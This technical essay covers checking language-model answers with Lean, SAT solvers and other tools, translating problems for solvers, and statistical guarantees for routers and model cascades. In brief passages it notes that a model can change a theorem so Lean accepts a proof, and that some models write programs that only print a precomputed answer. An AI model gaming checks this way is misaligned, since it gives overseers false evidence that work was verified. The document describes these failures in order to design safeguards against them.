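The certificate for a satisfiable logical formula is a satisfying assignment, which the checker puts into the formula. Showing that no assignment works requires a proof. In a resolution proof, each step combines two clauses. For example, "A is true or B is true" and "A is false or C is true" together imply "B is true or C is true". The proof ends when it reaches a contradiction. Each step is easy to check, but McConnell and colleagues note that the whole proof can be exponentially long.

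The user still has to trust the checker. A checker is usually much simpler than the solver, so it is more practical to prove correct. In a thesis on certifying the output of optimisation solvers, Oertel developed a proof format that works for several kinds of solver, along with a formally verified checker. A solver can produce these proofs without changing how it reasons.

Mathematicians can also write proofs as certificates, using a language such as Lean. A small trusted program called the kernel checks Lean proofs. But the kernel can accept a model's file that doesn't prove the intended theorem, for instance because the model changed the theorem. *FATE* (2025), a series of algebra benchmarks, therefore accepts a proof only if the theorem and definitions match the originals exactly. The file must also compile within 300 seconds and contain no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

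A certificate is equally valid however the model found it, so a satisfying assignment guessed by luck is as good as one from a solver.

### Language models with a formal checker

In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an answer-then-check system and tested it on 630 math competition problems. A small model answers each problem eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol translates the problem into a Lean statement with a blank for the answer. A second small model, the prover, then chooses an answer and writes a proof, with up to eight attempts. If Lean accepts none of the proofs, the system returns the most common of the eight original answers.

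With Qwen3.5-0.8B answering and a 1.7-billion-parameter prover, Lean accepted the right answer on 40.5% of problems. Including the fallback, the system got 59.8% right, compared with 52.9% for always taking the most common answer. The fallback was therefore right on about a third of the problems where Lean had not accepted the right answer. A system that treated every unproved answer as wrong would have rejected these correct answers.

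The check also takes a lot of computation. When a standard prover tried each candidate answer separately, it wrote an average of 104,700 tokens per problem. The new prover, which works on all the candidates together, reached the same accuracy with 16,400.

In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how far to trust an answer that Lean has accepted. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 378 problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, grouped them by final answer, translated the four most common answers into Lean and searched for proofs. With a general coding model as translator, they proved at least one answer for only 28% of problems. When the proved answers made up at least three quarters of the samples, the most common proved answer was right 96% of the time. When they made up less than a quarter, it was right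 only 20% of the time, although this figure comes from about ten problems. A proved answer can be wrong because Lean checks the formal statement, which may not match the question.

With a translator specialised in Lean, the system accepted answers to about 48% of the test problems, and 98% of these were right. Without Lean, the most common answer among the samples was right 91% of the time, and answering only when enough samples agreed gave 97% accuracy on 89% of problems. On problems this easy for the model, the formal check was therefore only about one percentage point more accurate than sample agreement, and it left far more problems to hand over. The check should help more where a model's samples often agree on a wrong answer, as Qwen3-4B's did on medical exam questions, but few such questions have a formal version.

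Some systems use a weaker check that is easier to mistake for a proof. In *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, Feng and Shi (2026) select answers by checking whether Lean accepts the translated statement as well formed, because provers succeed too rarely in a single attempt. They point out that a well-formed statement can still be false (for example, "2 + 2 = 5").

### Running all the candidates at once

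A system that can check answers can also run several methods at once and keep the first answer that passes, an approach called a parallel portfolio. Kerschke and colleagues note that if n solvers share one processor equally, the portfolio takes about n times as long as the fastest solver would alone. With n processors, it finishes almost as soon as the fastest solver but still does up to n times as much work in total. A selector avoids most of this extra work but sometimes chooses badly.

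A system can run a language model and a solver as a portfolio, starting both on the same formula and stopping when either produces a certificate that passes a check. This takes at most about twice the work of running the faster one alone, and nobody has to predict which will succeed. Without the check, the system would accept the first answer even if it was wrong.

In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin extended the idea to every possible program. His universal search gives each l-bit program a 1/2ˡ share of the computing time and checks every output. If an l-bit program finds an answer in time t, including the check, the search takes at most 2ˡ × t. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains that the check is essential because an arbitrary program could output anything.

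The factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so in theory universal search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant factor. But for a program of 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, that factor is roughly 10³⁰. If the program took a microsecond, the bound on the search would be about three million times the age of the universe.

In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) doubts that the constant has to be so large, since human brains did not evolve for mathematics and yet find proofs. He points out that every wasted bit in a program's description doubles the search time, so the speed of the search depends heavily on how compactly the method describes good ideas. Whether the constant can be made much smaller is still an open question. Universal search shows that a fast check is enough, in principle, to solve a problem without any knowledge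 of the subject. A language model that proposes likely answers early makes the same approach practical for some problems.

Hutter gives matrix multiplication as an example that doesn't suit universal search, because he knew of no way to verify a product faster than computing one. That limit applies to checks that never make a mistake. Freivalds' test is faster than computing the product because it accepts a tiny chance of error.

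### Where checking fails

Many questions have no certificate. If a model names a town as Marie Meurdrac's birthplace, nothing in the question or the answer shows whether it is right. The system can search for a source, but that search is the tool call the check was meant to avoid. Essays and advice may have no agreed standard for a right answer.

Some checks take as much work as solving the problem. In that case k equals c, and the condition m + k < p × c can never hold, since p is at most 1. One example is a calculator that checks a short product by computing it again. For other problems, only some of the requirements are easy to check. A program can quickly confirm that a round trip visits every city, but confirming that no shorter trip exists may be as hard as finding the shortest one. McConnell and colleagues give sorting as another example. Checking that a list is in order takes one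 pass, but the most efficient exact way they know to check that it still contains the original items is to sort both lists and compare them. A language model that sorts a long list of names could drop one and still pass the check for order.

A check can also fail to settle whether an answer is right. Bourigault and colleagues stress that a proof attempt can fail because the answer is wrong, but also because the translation was faulty, Lean's library lacked a needed fact, or time ran out. Only a disproof, such as a proof of the answer's negation, shows that the answer is wrong. The system therefore has to hand over undecided problems as well as those whose answers were disproved. If a fraction a of the model's right answers pass, and no wrong ones do, the condition becomes m + k < a × p × c. With a = 0.5, the system in the example of 1,000 problems makes 550 calls instead of 100, but still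 has no misses.

Repeated attempts weaken an imperfect check. Suppose a model always gets a product wrong, and each wrong answer has a one-in-nine chance of passing the remainder test for 9. With up to ten attempts, the chance that a wrong answer passes is 69%. If the check missed only one error in a million, that chance would be about ten in a million.

Prediction is still useful alongside a good check, because it can avoid an attempt that will probably fail. A wrong prediction wastes computation but doesn't let a wrong answer through. The table shows which kinds of problem allow this kind of checking, based on whether a program can check an answer with much less computation than it takes to find one.

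| Problem | Is there a cheap check? | How it works, or what prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two large matrices | Yes, with a tiny chance of error | Freivalds' test |
| Product of two very long numbers | Yes, with a tiny chance of error | Remainders after division by a random prime |
| Product of two short numbers | Only a partial one | An exact check repeats the multiplication |
| Factors of a long number | Yes | Multiply them |
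| Satisfiable formula | Yes | Put the assignment into the formula |
| Unsatisfiable formula | Sometimes | A verified checker reads the proof, which can be extremely long |
| Theorem already stated in Lean | Yes, once there is a proof | The kernel checks each step, but the search for a proof may fail |
| Mathematics problem in words | Sometimes | Someone or something must first translate it correctly |
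| Shortest round trip | Only a partial one | Confirming the route is easy, but confirming that it is the shortest may not be |
| Obscure fact | No | Checking means looking it up |
| Essay or advice | No | There may be no agreed right answer |

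## Putting the problem to the tool and using its answer

When an answer fails its check, or no quick check exists, the system can hand the problem to the tool. But proving the tool correct doesn't prove the final answer correct, because the model still has to write the tool's input and use its output.

### The success rate of the whole route

Getting an answer from a tool takes three steps. The model states the problem in the tool's language, the tool returns a result within the time limit, and the model reads that result correctly. Suppose these steps succeed with probabilities 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, each given that the earlier ones succeeded. The whole route then succeeds with probability

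0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.92.

This 92% is q in the cost rule. A model that is right 95% of the time without the tool should therefore solve the problem itself, even when calls are free.

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) tested an early system for passing logic problems to solvers. One of its test sets, PrOntoQA, consists of artificial deduction problems, such as working out whether a fictional character is shy. GPT-4 got 98.8% of these right by reasoning in words but only 83.2% by translating them for a solver, even though the solver could run every translation.

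### Translating a problem for a solver

Logic-LM divides the work into the same three steps. A language model turns the problem into formulas, a solver works out what follows from them, and an interpreter matches the result to one of the answer options. For example, the model turns "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" into blue_book > yellow_book, where each variable is a position from 1 to 5.

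On harder problems, translation was the weak step. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, 79.9% of GPT-4's translations ran, and 80.4% of those led to the right answer. On questions from the US law school admission test, only 32.6% ran, and 60.0% of those led to the right answer. When a translation didn't run, the system reasoned in words instead. With this fallback, it scored 8 percentage points higher on both sets than reasoning in words alone.

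Pan and colleagues also returned the solver's error messages to the model so it could revise its formulas. More of the translations then ran (85.8% on FOLIO and 39.8% on the law school questions), but the share of these that gave the right answer fell slightly on both sets. An error message helps a model write a formula that runs, but it doesn't show whether the formula matches the original problem.

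Newer models are better at translating problems for a solver, but they also solve more problems alone. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for six models on three kinds of scheduling problem and a set of logic puzzles. Translating did worse than solving directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set. Solvers help most when there are too many possibilities for the model to search. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on logic puzzles with grids of up to 12 by 12. At the largest size, the model solved none of the puzzles alone and all of them with a solver.

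### Choosing among solvers

The choice of language also affects how well a model translates. In *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 translate problems into three languages. First-order logic expresses statements about "all" and "some", logic programming chains together if-then rules, and SAT states conditions that a solution must satisfy. In another version, GPT-4 read a short description of what each language is good for, then picked one for each problem. The table gives the percentage of right answers and, in brackets, the percentage of translations that ran.

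| Language | Deduction from rules | Ordering puzzles | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programming | 78.8 (98.5) | 36.3 (74.3) | 69.3 (83.3) |
| First-order logic | 95.5 (97.8) | 42.0 (32.0) | 79.7 (76.0) |
| SAT | 63.8 (68.3) | 90.0 (93.7) | 78.7 (77.0) |
| GPT-4 picks | 96.0 (98.2) | 91.3 (94.3) | 96.0 (96.3) |

Some of these scores overstate how well a language worked. Only 32% of the ordering puzzles ran in first-order logic, and 89% of those came out right, or 28% of all the puzzles. The other 14 points of the score are what random guessing among five options would add on the puzzles that didn't run.

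Some formal languages can't easily express certain problems. "Birds fly, except penguins" lets you conclude that Tweety the bird flies, until you learn that Tweety is a penguin. Many solvers, including the widely used Z3, never withdraw a conclusion when given more facts. Ishay and Lee compared Z3 with answer set programming, a language designed for rules with exceptions. On one set of problems with such rules, five models averaged 92.9% accuracy with answer set programming and 35.8% with Z3, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

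Picking a suitable solver takes much less skill than writing its input. Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, built a system with four solvers and tested it on a mixture of five problem sets.

| Model | Picked the expected solver | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97.7% | 12.6% |

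Training Qwen-2.5-7B on GPT-4o's translations raised its accuracy to 50.1%. The "expected" solver is the one the researchers assigned to each problem set, so a model could pick it by recognising the set's style. Real requests may be harder to match to a solver.

When a request combines several problems, the system has to separate them first. When Xu and colleagues put three problems in one prompt, the GPT-4o system got all three right 54.4% of the time. If it had solved each problem independently with 92.1% accuracy, it would have got all three right 78% of the time.

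### Translations that run but state the wrong problem

If a translation doesn't run, the system gets an error message and can try again or let the model answer without the solver. If a translation runs but encodes the wrong problem, the solver returns an answer that looks just like a correct one. Stronger models make fewer errors of both kinds, but their remaining errors are harder to notice. In Xu and colleagues' system, most of the small models' failures came from formulas that broke the solver's syntax rules, while most of GPT-4o's came from formulas that ran but were wrong, or from misreading the solver's output.

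Revision has the same effect. Ishay and Lee sorted the faulty programs that four models wrote for three sets of puzzles, both before and after the models revised them using the solver's output.

| What the program does | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't run | 360 | 18 |
| Takes longer than 80 seconds | 17 | 9 |
| Finds no solution | 116 | 104 |
| Returns a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

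In the first three rows, the system can detect that something is wrong. "No solution" reveals an error only because every puzzle has a solution. If the question were whether a schedule is possible, "no" would look like a valid answer. In this system, the model also decided whether to accept the solver's result. Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek-V3.

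The mistakes can be trivial. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues examined 80 programs that ran but failed to give a correct plan. Most misstated a condition, for example by treating the start of a time slot as its end.

Calling the tool is more worthwhile when the system can detect failures and use the model's own answer instead. In the example at the start of this section, translation fails on 5% of problems. Suppose that on 3% of problems it fails by producing a translation that doesn't run. The tool runs out of time on another 1.9%, so the system can detect a failure on 4.9% of problems. If the model answered 95% of those correctly, the route with this fallback would succeed 96.8% of the time, which is better than the model answering alone. Problems that are hard to translate are probably harder to answer too, but if calls are free, calling the tool is still better as long as the model gets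 at least 58% of the fallback problems right. A developer should therefore measure q with the fallback included.

### Formal statements of mathematics

Mathematics provides the best data on wrong translations, because researchers have compared many formal statements with their originals. A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same as the original. Lean's kernel checks the proof of whatever statement it receives, whether or not it is faithful.

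In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5.2 agent translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of the translations (87.2%) as well formed, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of those were unfaithful. Lean's error messages helped the agent write more well-formed statements but also led it to write more unfaithful ones. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed statements, 9 of which failed the researchers' test for faithfulness. With the error messages, it produced 203, of which 76 failed.

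According to one textbook statement, a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's version didn't require the matrices to have inverses. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but lacks the identity. The formal statement is therefore false, and a search for its proof will fail. The opposite error, a translation that is true whatever the original said, is more dangerous because the kernel would accept a proof of it. Some translations in the study had this error.

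No test for faithfulness is as reliable as the kernel, partly because *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that an ambiguous sentence may not have a single correct translation. Researchers use several imperfect ones:

- **Language models as judges.** Zhang and colleagues accepted a well-formed statement if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample of another system's translations, this rule agreed with most human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. Only 2 of the 46 statements it accepted were unfaithful.
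- **Proof of equivalence.** If a trusted formal version exists, a prover can try to show that each version implies the other. This worked for 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations. The other 70 remained undecided.
- **Comparison phrase by phrase.** Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, link each phrase of the original to its formal counterpart, since a single verdict on the whole statement doesn't show where the meaning changed.

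Proofs of equivalence are most useful in training, because a user's new problem doesn't come with a correct formula to compare against. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trains models on puzzles that an earlier project generated from logical formulas, so the correct formula is already known. Z3 checks whether any assignment satisfies only one of the two formulas, the model's or the known one. If none does, the model earns as much reward for the translation as for a right answer.

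The newest models make far fewer detectable errors on these tests. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote well-formed translations of 94% and 96% of Zhang and colleagues' statements. GPT-5.2, the only judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but a closer review found translation errors in just 4. Nobody reviewed the translations it accepted, so the models' full error rates are unknown. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

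As translators improve, a larger share of a judge's rejections are mistaken. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a model's statements are unfaithful, 79% of the rejections are correct, but that falls to 8% if only 1% of the statements are unfaithful. In the second case, a router that treated every rejection as a failed translation would mostly discard faithful ones.

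Advanced mathematics is harder to translate and to judge. Patel, Arias and colleagues' *MathAtlas* (2026) is a benchmark drawn from graduate textbooks. The best system wrote well-formed and faithful versions of only 9.8% of its theorems, examples and exercises. The systems were open models with at most 120 billion parameters, so leading models may do much better. GPT-5.2, the best judge of faithfulness tested, judged 80% of the statements correctly.

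### Copying the tool's answer

After the tool returns a result, the model has to decide what to do with it. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) studied agents that sorted scientific papers into 40 subjects. Their tool was a graph neural network, a model that learns from links between items, here citations between papers. A prompt told the agents to consult their tools before answering, so the study measured what they did with the result, not whether they chose to call the tool.

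An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network 98% to 99% of the time. This was much more trust than the network's accuracy justified, which ranged from 30% on papers linked by citation mostly to papers on other subjects to 71% on papers linked mostly to papers on the same subject. The agent could also ask for a score indicating that the network was probably wrong, but in 83% of cases it made a single call.

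The researchers compared each agent's accuracy with what it could have reached by choosing, with hindsight, the best of three answers: its own with the network, its own without any tool, and its own after looking up the subjects of neighbouring papers. Where most neighbours shared a paper's subject, the 3B model fell short by 12 percentage points and the 7B model by 22. The 7B model lost more because it had a better alternative. It got 81% right using the neighbours' subjects, but when it had the network it copied the network's answers, which were 71% right. For the other papers, the two models' losses didn't differ significantly. Models from other families copied the network less, with Mistral-7B agreeing with it 53% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 60%.

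The network was not a verified tool, which limits how far the findings apply to verified tools. If a calculator receives the right input, a model should copy its answer. But a model that copies without checking will also copy the answer when the input is wrong. In the earlier example of a bill for 82 items at 127 euros each, a rough estimate of 80 × 130 = 10,400 would have shown that 3556 was wrong. The study didn't test whether agents make such comparisons, but an agent that makes one call and repeats the result has no chance to do so.

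### Understanding a problem without solving it

Part of the circularity argument still applies to translation, because translating a problem requires understanding it. The tool can't supply that understanding because it receives only the formula. A router, by contrast, can predict a model's failure without understanding the problem, as the probe on an embedding model did.

A model that misreads a problem when answering alone may misread it again when translating it for a tool. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence consistent with this. The researchers asked three models to write programs that solve scheduling problems and puzzles, and examined the reasoning that came before each program. In 84 cases the reasoning reached a wrong answer but the program computed its own answer, and 37 of those programs returned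 the same wrong answer as the reasoning. Agreement between a model's unaided answer and its tool's answer is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between two independent sources.

But translating a problem doesn't require solving it. In the study, 85% of the models' reasoning still included attempts to solve the problem, even though the prompt told them to leave that to the program. If these attempts were necessary for translation, a solver would be useless on exactly the problems that a model can't solve.

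To test this, the researchers replaced the names, times and other values in two kinds of scheduling problem with placeholders such as Person1 and T1. The program received the real values only when it ran, so the models could describe the structure of the problem but had almost nothing to solve. They wrote 97% less text trying to solve the problems, and accuracy didn't fall. The experiment covered only two models, but it shows that they could state these problems correctly without solving them.

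Placeholders also prevent a model from writing the answer from its reasoning into its program, because the model doesn't have the values that make up the answer. Some programs simply printed that answer, which made the tool pointless because nothing had computed or checked it. When the answer was wrong, all 19 such programs were wrong too.

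## Attaching a statistical guarantee

A developer can state a bound on a router's errors even if the router's scores are weak or badly calibrated. The developer sets the threshold for sending problems to the tool using calibration problems, which have known answers and weren't used to build the router. The bound comes from counting the router's mistakes on these problems, so it doesn't require the scores to be good estimates. It holds for a stated number of problems, unlike the consistency of a learned deferral rule, which concerns unlimited data. The tool's competence matters in this step only for labeling the calibration problems.

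### Which rate the bound covers

In the example of 1,000 problems, the ten misses made up 10% of the problems that needed the tool, 1.4% of the unaided answers and 1% of all problems. A bound on one of these rates can hold while another is high.

Suppose a requirement limits the unrouted error rate to 5%, and 100 of 1,000 problems need the tool. A router sends the tool 60 of those 100, along with 140 problems that don't need it. The model answers the other 800 alone and gets 40 wrong, which is 5%. The router meets the requirement even though it misses 40% of the problems that need the tool.

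Many published guarantees cover the remaining rate, which is the share of all problems that the model answers wrongly unaided. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that keeps 10 of 100 queries and gets two of them wrong. The model is wrong on 20% of the queries it keeps but only 2% of all queries.

### Conformal risk control

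Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced a way to set a threshold so that an average loss stays below a chosen limit, α. To limit the miss rate, a developer can apply it as follows:

1. Collect n calibration problems that need the tool.
2. Have the router score each one, with higher scores meaning greater need.
3. For each possible threshold, count the problems that score below it. These are the misses, m.
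4. Use the highest threshold for which (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 100 problems and a limit of 10%, the threshold may miss at most nine. The router in the example missed ten, and 11/101 is 10.9%, so its developer would have to lower the threshold slightly. For a general loss L between 0 and B, the condition is

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra miss stands for the next problem that will need the tool. The developer doesn't know whether the threshold will miss that problem, so the method counts it as a miss, which can only make the threshold more cautious. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration problems and the new one could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution. The new problem is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so if a threshold misses at most 10% of them, the chance that it misses the new problem is at most 10%.

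According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this guarantee is an average over both the new problem and the random choice of calibration problems. A developer has only one calibration set, and it may be an unlucky one. With 100 calibration problems, nine allowed misses and no tied scores, the threshold's true miss rate has a 45% chance of exceeding 10% and a 5.5% chance of exceeding 15%.

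The variation shrinks with more calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that marks polyps in medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the share missed averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. On a different task with 4,000 calibration images, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

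### Why the unrouted error rate is harder to bound

The proof also requires that the loss never rises as the router hands over more problems. The miss rate meets this condition, but the unrouted error rate doesn't. If the example router sent the tool another 100 problems that the model would have got right, the same ten errors would be spread over 630 unaided answers instead of 730, and the unrouted error rate would rise from 1.4% to 1.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can exceed its limit by almost any amount when the loss can rise like this.

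*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) starts by replacing the unrouted error rate with an average loss over all problems. The loss is 1 for a wrong unaided answer, 0 for a right one and α for a problem handed over to the tool. This average is at most α exactly when the unrouted error rate is at most α.

One possible repair replaces each problem's loss with the highest loss it would have at the current threshold or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains that this keeps the guarantee for a finite number of problems, whereas applying the same correction to the average loss gives a guarantee only in the limit of unlimited data. But correcting each problem's loss doesn't help here, because every problem has a loss of α once the router hands it over, which makes every corrected loss at least α. Adding the extra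 loss of 1 for the new problem then pushes the average above α at every threshold, so the router has to hand over everything.

Angelopoulos instead keeps the original loss and adds an allowance for how unstable the threshold is:

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1).

Here K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of problems when the developer removes one problem. If α is 2%, n is 1,000 and K averages 5, the allowance is about 1 percentage point. The published result adds this allowance directly to the limit on the unrouted error rate. But the derivation gives it as a share of all problems, so it must first be divided by the share that the model answers alone. If the model answers 73% alone, the allowance rises to 1.3 points.

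### Learn-then-Test

A developer who wants assurance about the threshold actually in use can choose it by hypothesis testing. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, introduced this approach, and *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets out the steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration results.
2. For each threshold, take as the hypothesis to disprove that its true error rate is α or more.
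3. Calculate a p-value, which bounds the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed if that hypothesis were true.
4. Accept the thresholds whose p-values are small enough, using a correction that keeps the chance of accepting any bad threshold below δ.

The developer can then use the passing threshold that makes the fewest tool calls, or hand every problem to the tool if no threshold passes. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the chosen threshold's true error rate is below α. The method works for the unrouted error rate because it tests each threshold separately and doesn't need the rate to fall steadily.

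A simple p-value for m problems with a measured error rate r below α is

p = exp(−2m(α − r)²).

For the unrouted error rate, m counts only the problems that the model answers alone. If the example router's ten errors in 730 answers came from calibration problems, this formula would give an upper bound of 5.9% at 95% confidence. This bound is loose for rare errors because the formula allows for the worst case. An exact binomial test on the same counts would give an upper bound of 2.3%.

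These figures are for one threshold. For 20 thresholds, the simplest correction is to test each at δ/20. Fixed-sequence testing instead starts with the most cautious threshold and tests each in turn at the full δ, stopping at the first failure. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with an exact binomial bound for models that pick the best of up to 20 responses. The system first makes a shortlist, then picks a response from it or abstains.

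The guarantee for the second stage covers only cases where the shortlist contains the response people prefer. For a guarantee on the whole system, Li and colleagues also assume that the shortlist gets no worse as confidence rises, which they support with experiments. They use the same calibration set for both stages, and because the shortlist's length depends on that set, the binomial bound isn't strictly exact. Using a fresh set for the second stage would fix this.

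| | Conformal risk control | Learn-then-Test |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable rates | Those that never rise as the router hands over more, such as the miss rate | Any, including the unrouted error rate |
| Promise | The rate is at most α on average over calibration sets | The chosen threshold's true rate is below α, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Fewest cases for a 1% limit | 99 | 299 at 95% confidence |

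The last row assumes that the router makes no mistakes on the calibration problems. For Learn-then-Test, it also assumes that the developer uses the exact test with a single threshold or a fixed sequence. Even with no misses in 99 cases, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%.

### How many problems a claim needs

The figure of 299 is chosen so that a bad router would rarely pass by luck. If a router's true error rate is 1%, its chance of making no errors on n independently sampled problems is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Claiming an error rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 problems without an error.

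For a claim about the unrouted error rate, these must be problems that the router left to the model. For a claim about the miss rate, they must be problems that needed the tool, and the developer has to find those by labelling. If one problem in ten needs the tool, finding 299 takes about 2,990 labelled problems. More errors require larger samples:

| Errors or misses seen | Unrouted problems for "unrouted error rate below 1%" | Labelled problems for "miss rate below 1%" |
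|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 2,990 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,730 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,280 |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,730 |

The developer has to fix the sample size in advance, since adding problems until the count looks good enough raises the chance of a false pass. Using the smallest sample also risks failing a router that meets the limit. A router with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 299 problems.

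### Meeting the bound with a useless signal

A signal that has nothing to do with tool need can still satisfy these bounds. Suppose a router gives problems random scores and must keep its miss rate to 10%. It will send the tool about 90% of the problems that need it and about 90% of those that don't. In the running example, that means roughly 900 calls, compared with 270 for the original router and about 655 for a router with an AUROC of 0.75. All three have the same miss rate, so a guarantee is little help in judging a router unless the developer also reports how many calls it makes.

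Random scores are even less useful when the limit is on the error rate among unrouted problems. The model gets 10% of all problems wrong, so it will also get about 10% of any randomly chosen group wrong. To meet a 1% limit, the router has to send every problem to the tool.

Even a perfect signal can't avoid all calls. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If a model is wrong on a share μ of problems and the limit on errors among the answers it gives is α, it must withhold at least

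(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its answers. With μ = 10% and α = 1%, this is 9.1%. Handing over 91 of the 100 problems that the model gets wrong leaves nine errors in 909 answers, just under 1%.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, using six open models and tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. At strict limits, one statistical test certified a threshold for 51 of the combinations, another for 72 and a third for 80. In many of the others, the model's error rate was far above the limit. On the Natural Questions dataset, for example, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so meeting a 10% limit would require withholding at least 78% of answers.

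Despite its title, the paper gives a Learn-then-Test guarantee, which is a high-probability bound on errors among the answers given. The guarantee follows from the procedure if the calibration problems are independent. No certified threshold exceeded its error limit on the test problems in the main split.

### Guarantees for cascades of models

Several systems from 2026 attach statistical guarantees to cascades. The same methods apply to the answers that the smaller models keep, even though the larger models in a cascade are not verified tools.

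In *RouteNLP*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) built a cascade of four models for business tasks such as sorting customer requests. They state that the system will keep an answer that falls below the quality standard on at most 5% of queries. With 500 calibration examples for each task and model, the measured rate was 4.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 6.6%. With 100 examples, it was 7.2%. In an eight-week pilot with weekly recalibration, it was 4.8%.

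The guarantee that Guo and colleagues state doesn't follow from their procedure. They look only at the answers that met the standard and set the threshold so that the system keeps about 95% of them. This limits unneeded calls to larger models but doesn't limit the bad answers it keeps. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are bad and its uncertainty is unrelated to quality. The system would then keep about 95% of the bad answers too, leaving about 28.5% of all queries with a bad answer. The 4.2% is therefore only a test result for these tasks and models.

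In *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026), each model answers a multiple-choice question 16 times. The system keeps the answers that came up often enough, with the cut-off chosen so that this set contains the right answer at least 1 − α of the time. If the set has only one answer, the system returns it. Otherwise, the question goes to the next model. For example, a model might choose A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. With a strict cut-off, only A stays in the set and the system returns it, but with a looser one, B stays too and the question goes to the next model.

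They prove that with K models, the system returns a wrong answer from a single-answer set on at most K × α of all questions. This follows because a model can make this error only if its set leaves out the right answer, which happens at most α of the time. They also give a tighter bound of α, but it assumes, without proof, that the sets are just as reliable on the questions where the cascade stops. With two models and α at 10%, the final set left out the right answer on 13.0% of medical exam questions in MedMCQA, which is within the proved bound of 20% but above the tighter bound of 10%.

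Neither bound covers questions where no model reaches a single answer and the system returns the last model's most frequent answer. On two hard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the small Llama model handed every question to the next model at the 10% level. Its typical set on MMLU-Pro contained all ten options, so it included the right answer but ruled out none of the wrong ones.

Sun and colleagues divide one overall error limit among the models in a cascade. At most one model answers each query, so the models' contributions to the overall error rate add up. After fixing the thresholds, the researchers check each model's contribution on separate data, using the same (m + 1)/(n + 1) rule. They use the cascade only if every model passes.

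Their proof is sound, but it bounds the chance that a cascade both passes the checks and then accepts a wrong answer, not the error rate of a cascade that has passed. A cascade that is wrong half the time but passes the checks only once in a hundred tries adds just 0.5% to the chance that the proof bounds. Answers from the fallback, which the system uses when no model is confident enough, also count as zero error.

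The main results use a very loose error limit of 45%. On MMLU, the smallest of the three models alone was wrong only 25% of the time, and the certified cascade was wrong 17% of the time. At a limit of 30%, the MMLU cascade failed its checks. The middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the certified cascade on all three benchmarks.

A router with a verified tool has a similar gap, because a bound on unaided answers doesn't cover errors in using the tool. If the tool route succeeds 92% of the time, the example router's 270 calls produce about 22 wrong answers, more than twice the number of misses.

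### What voids a guarantee

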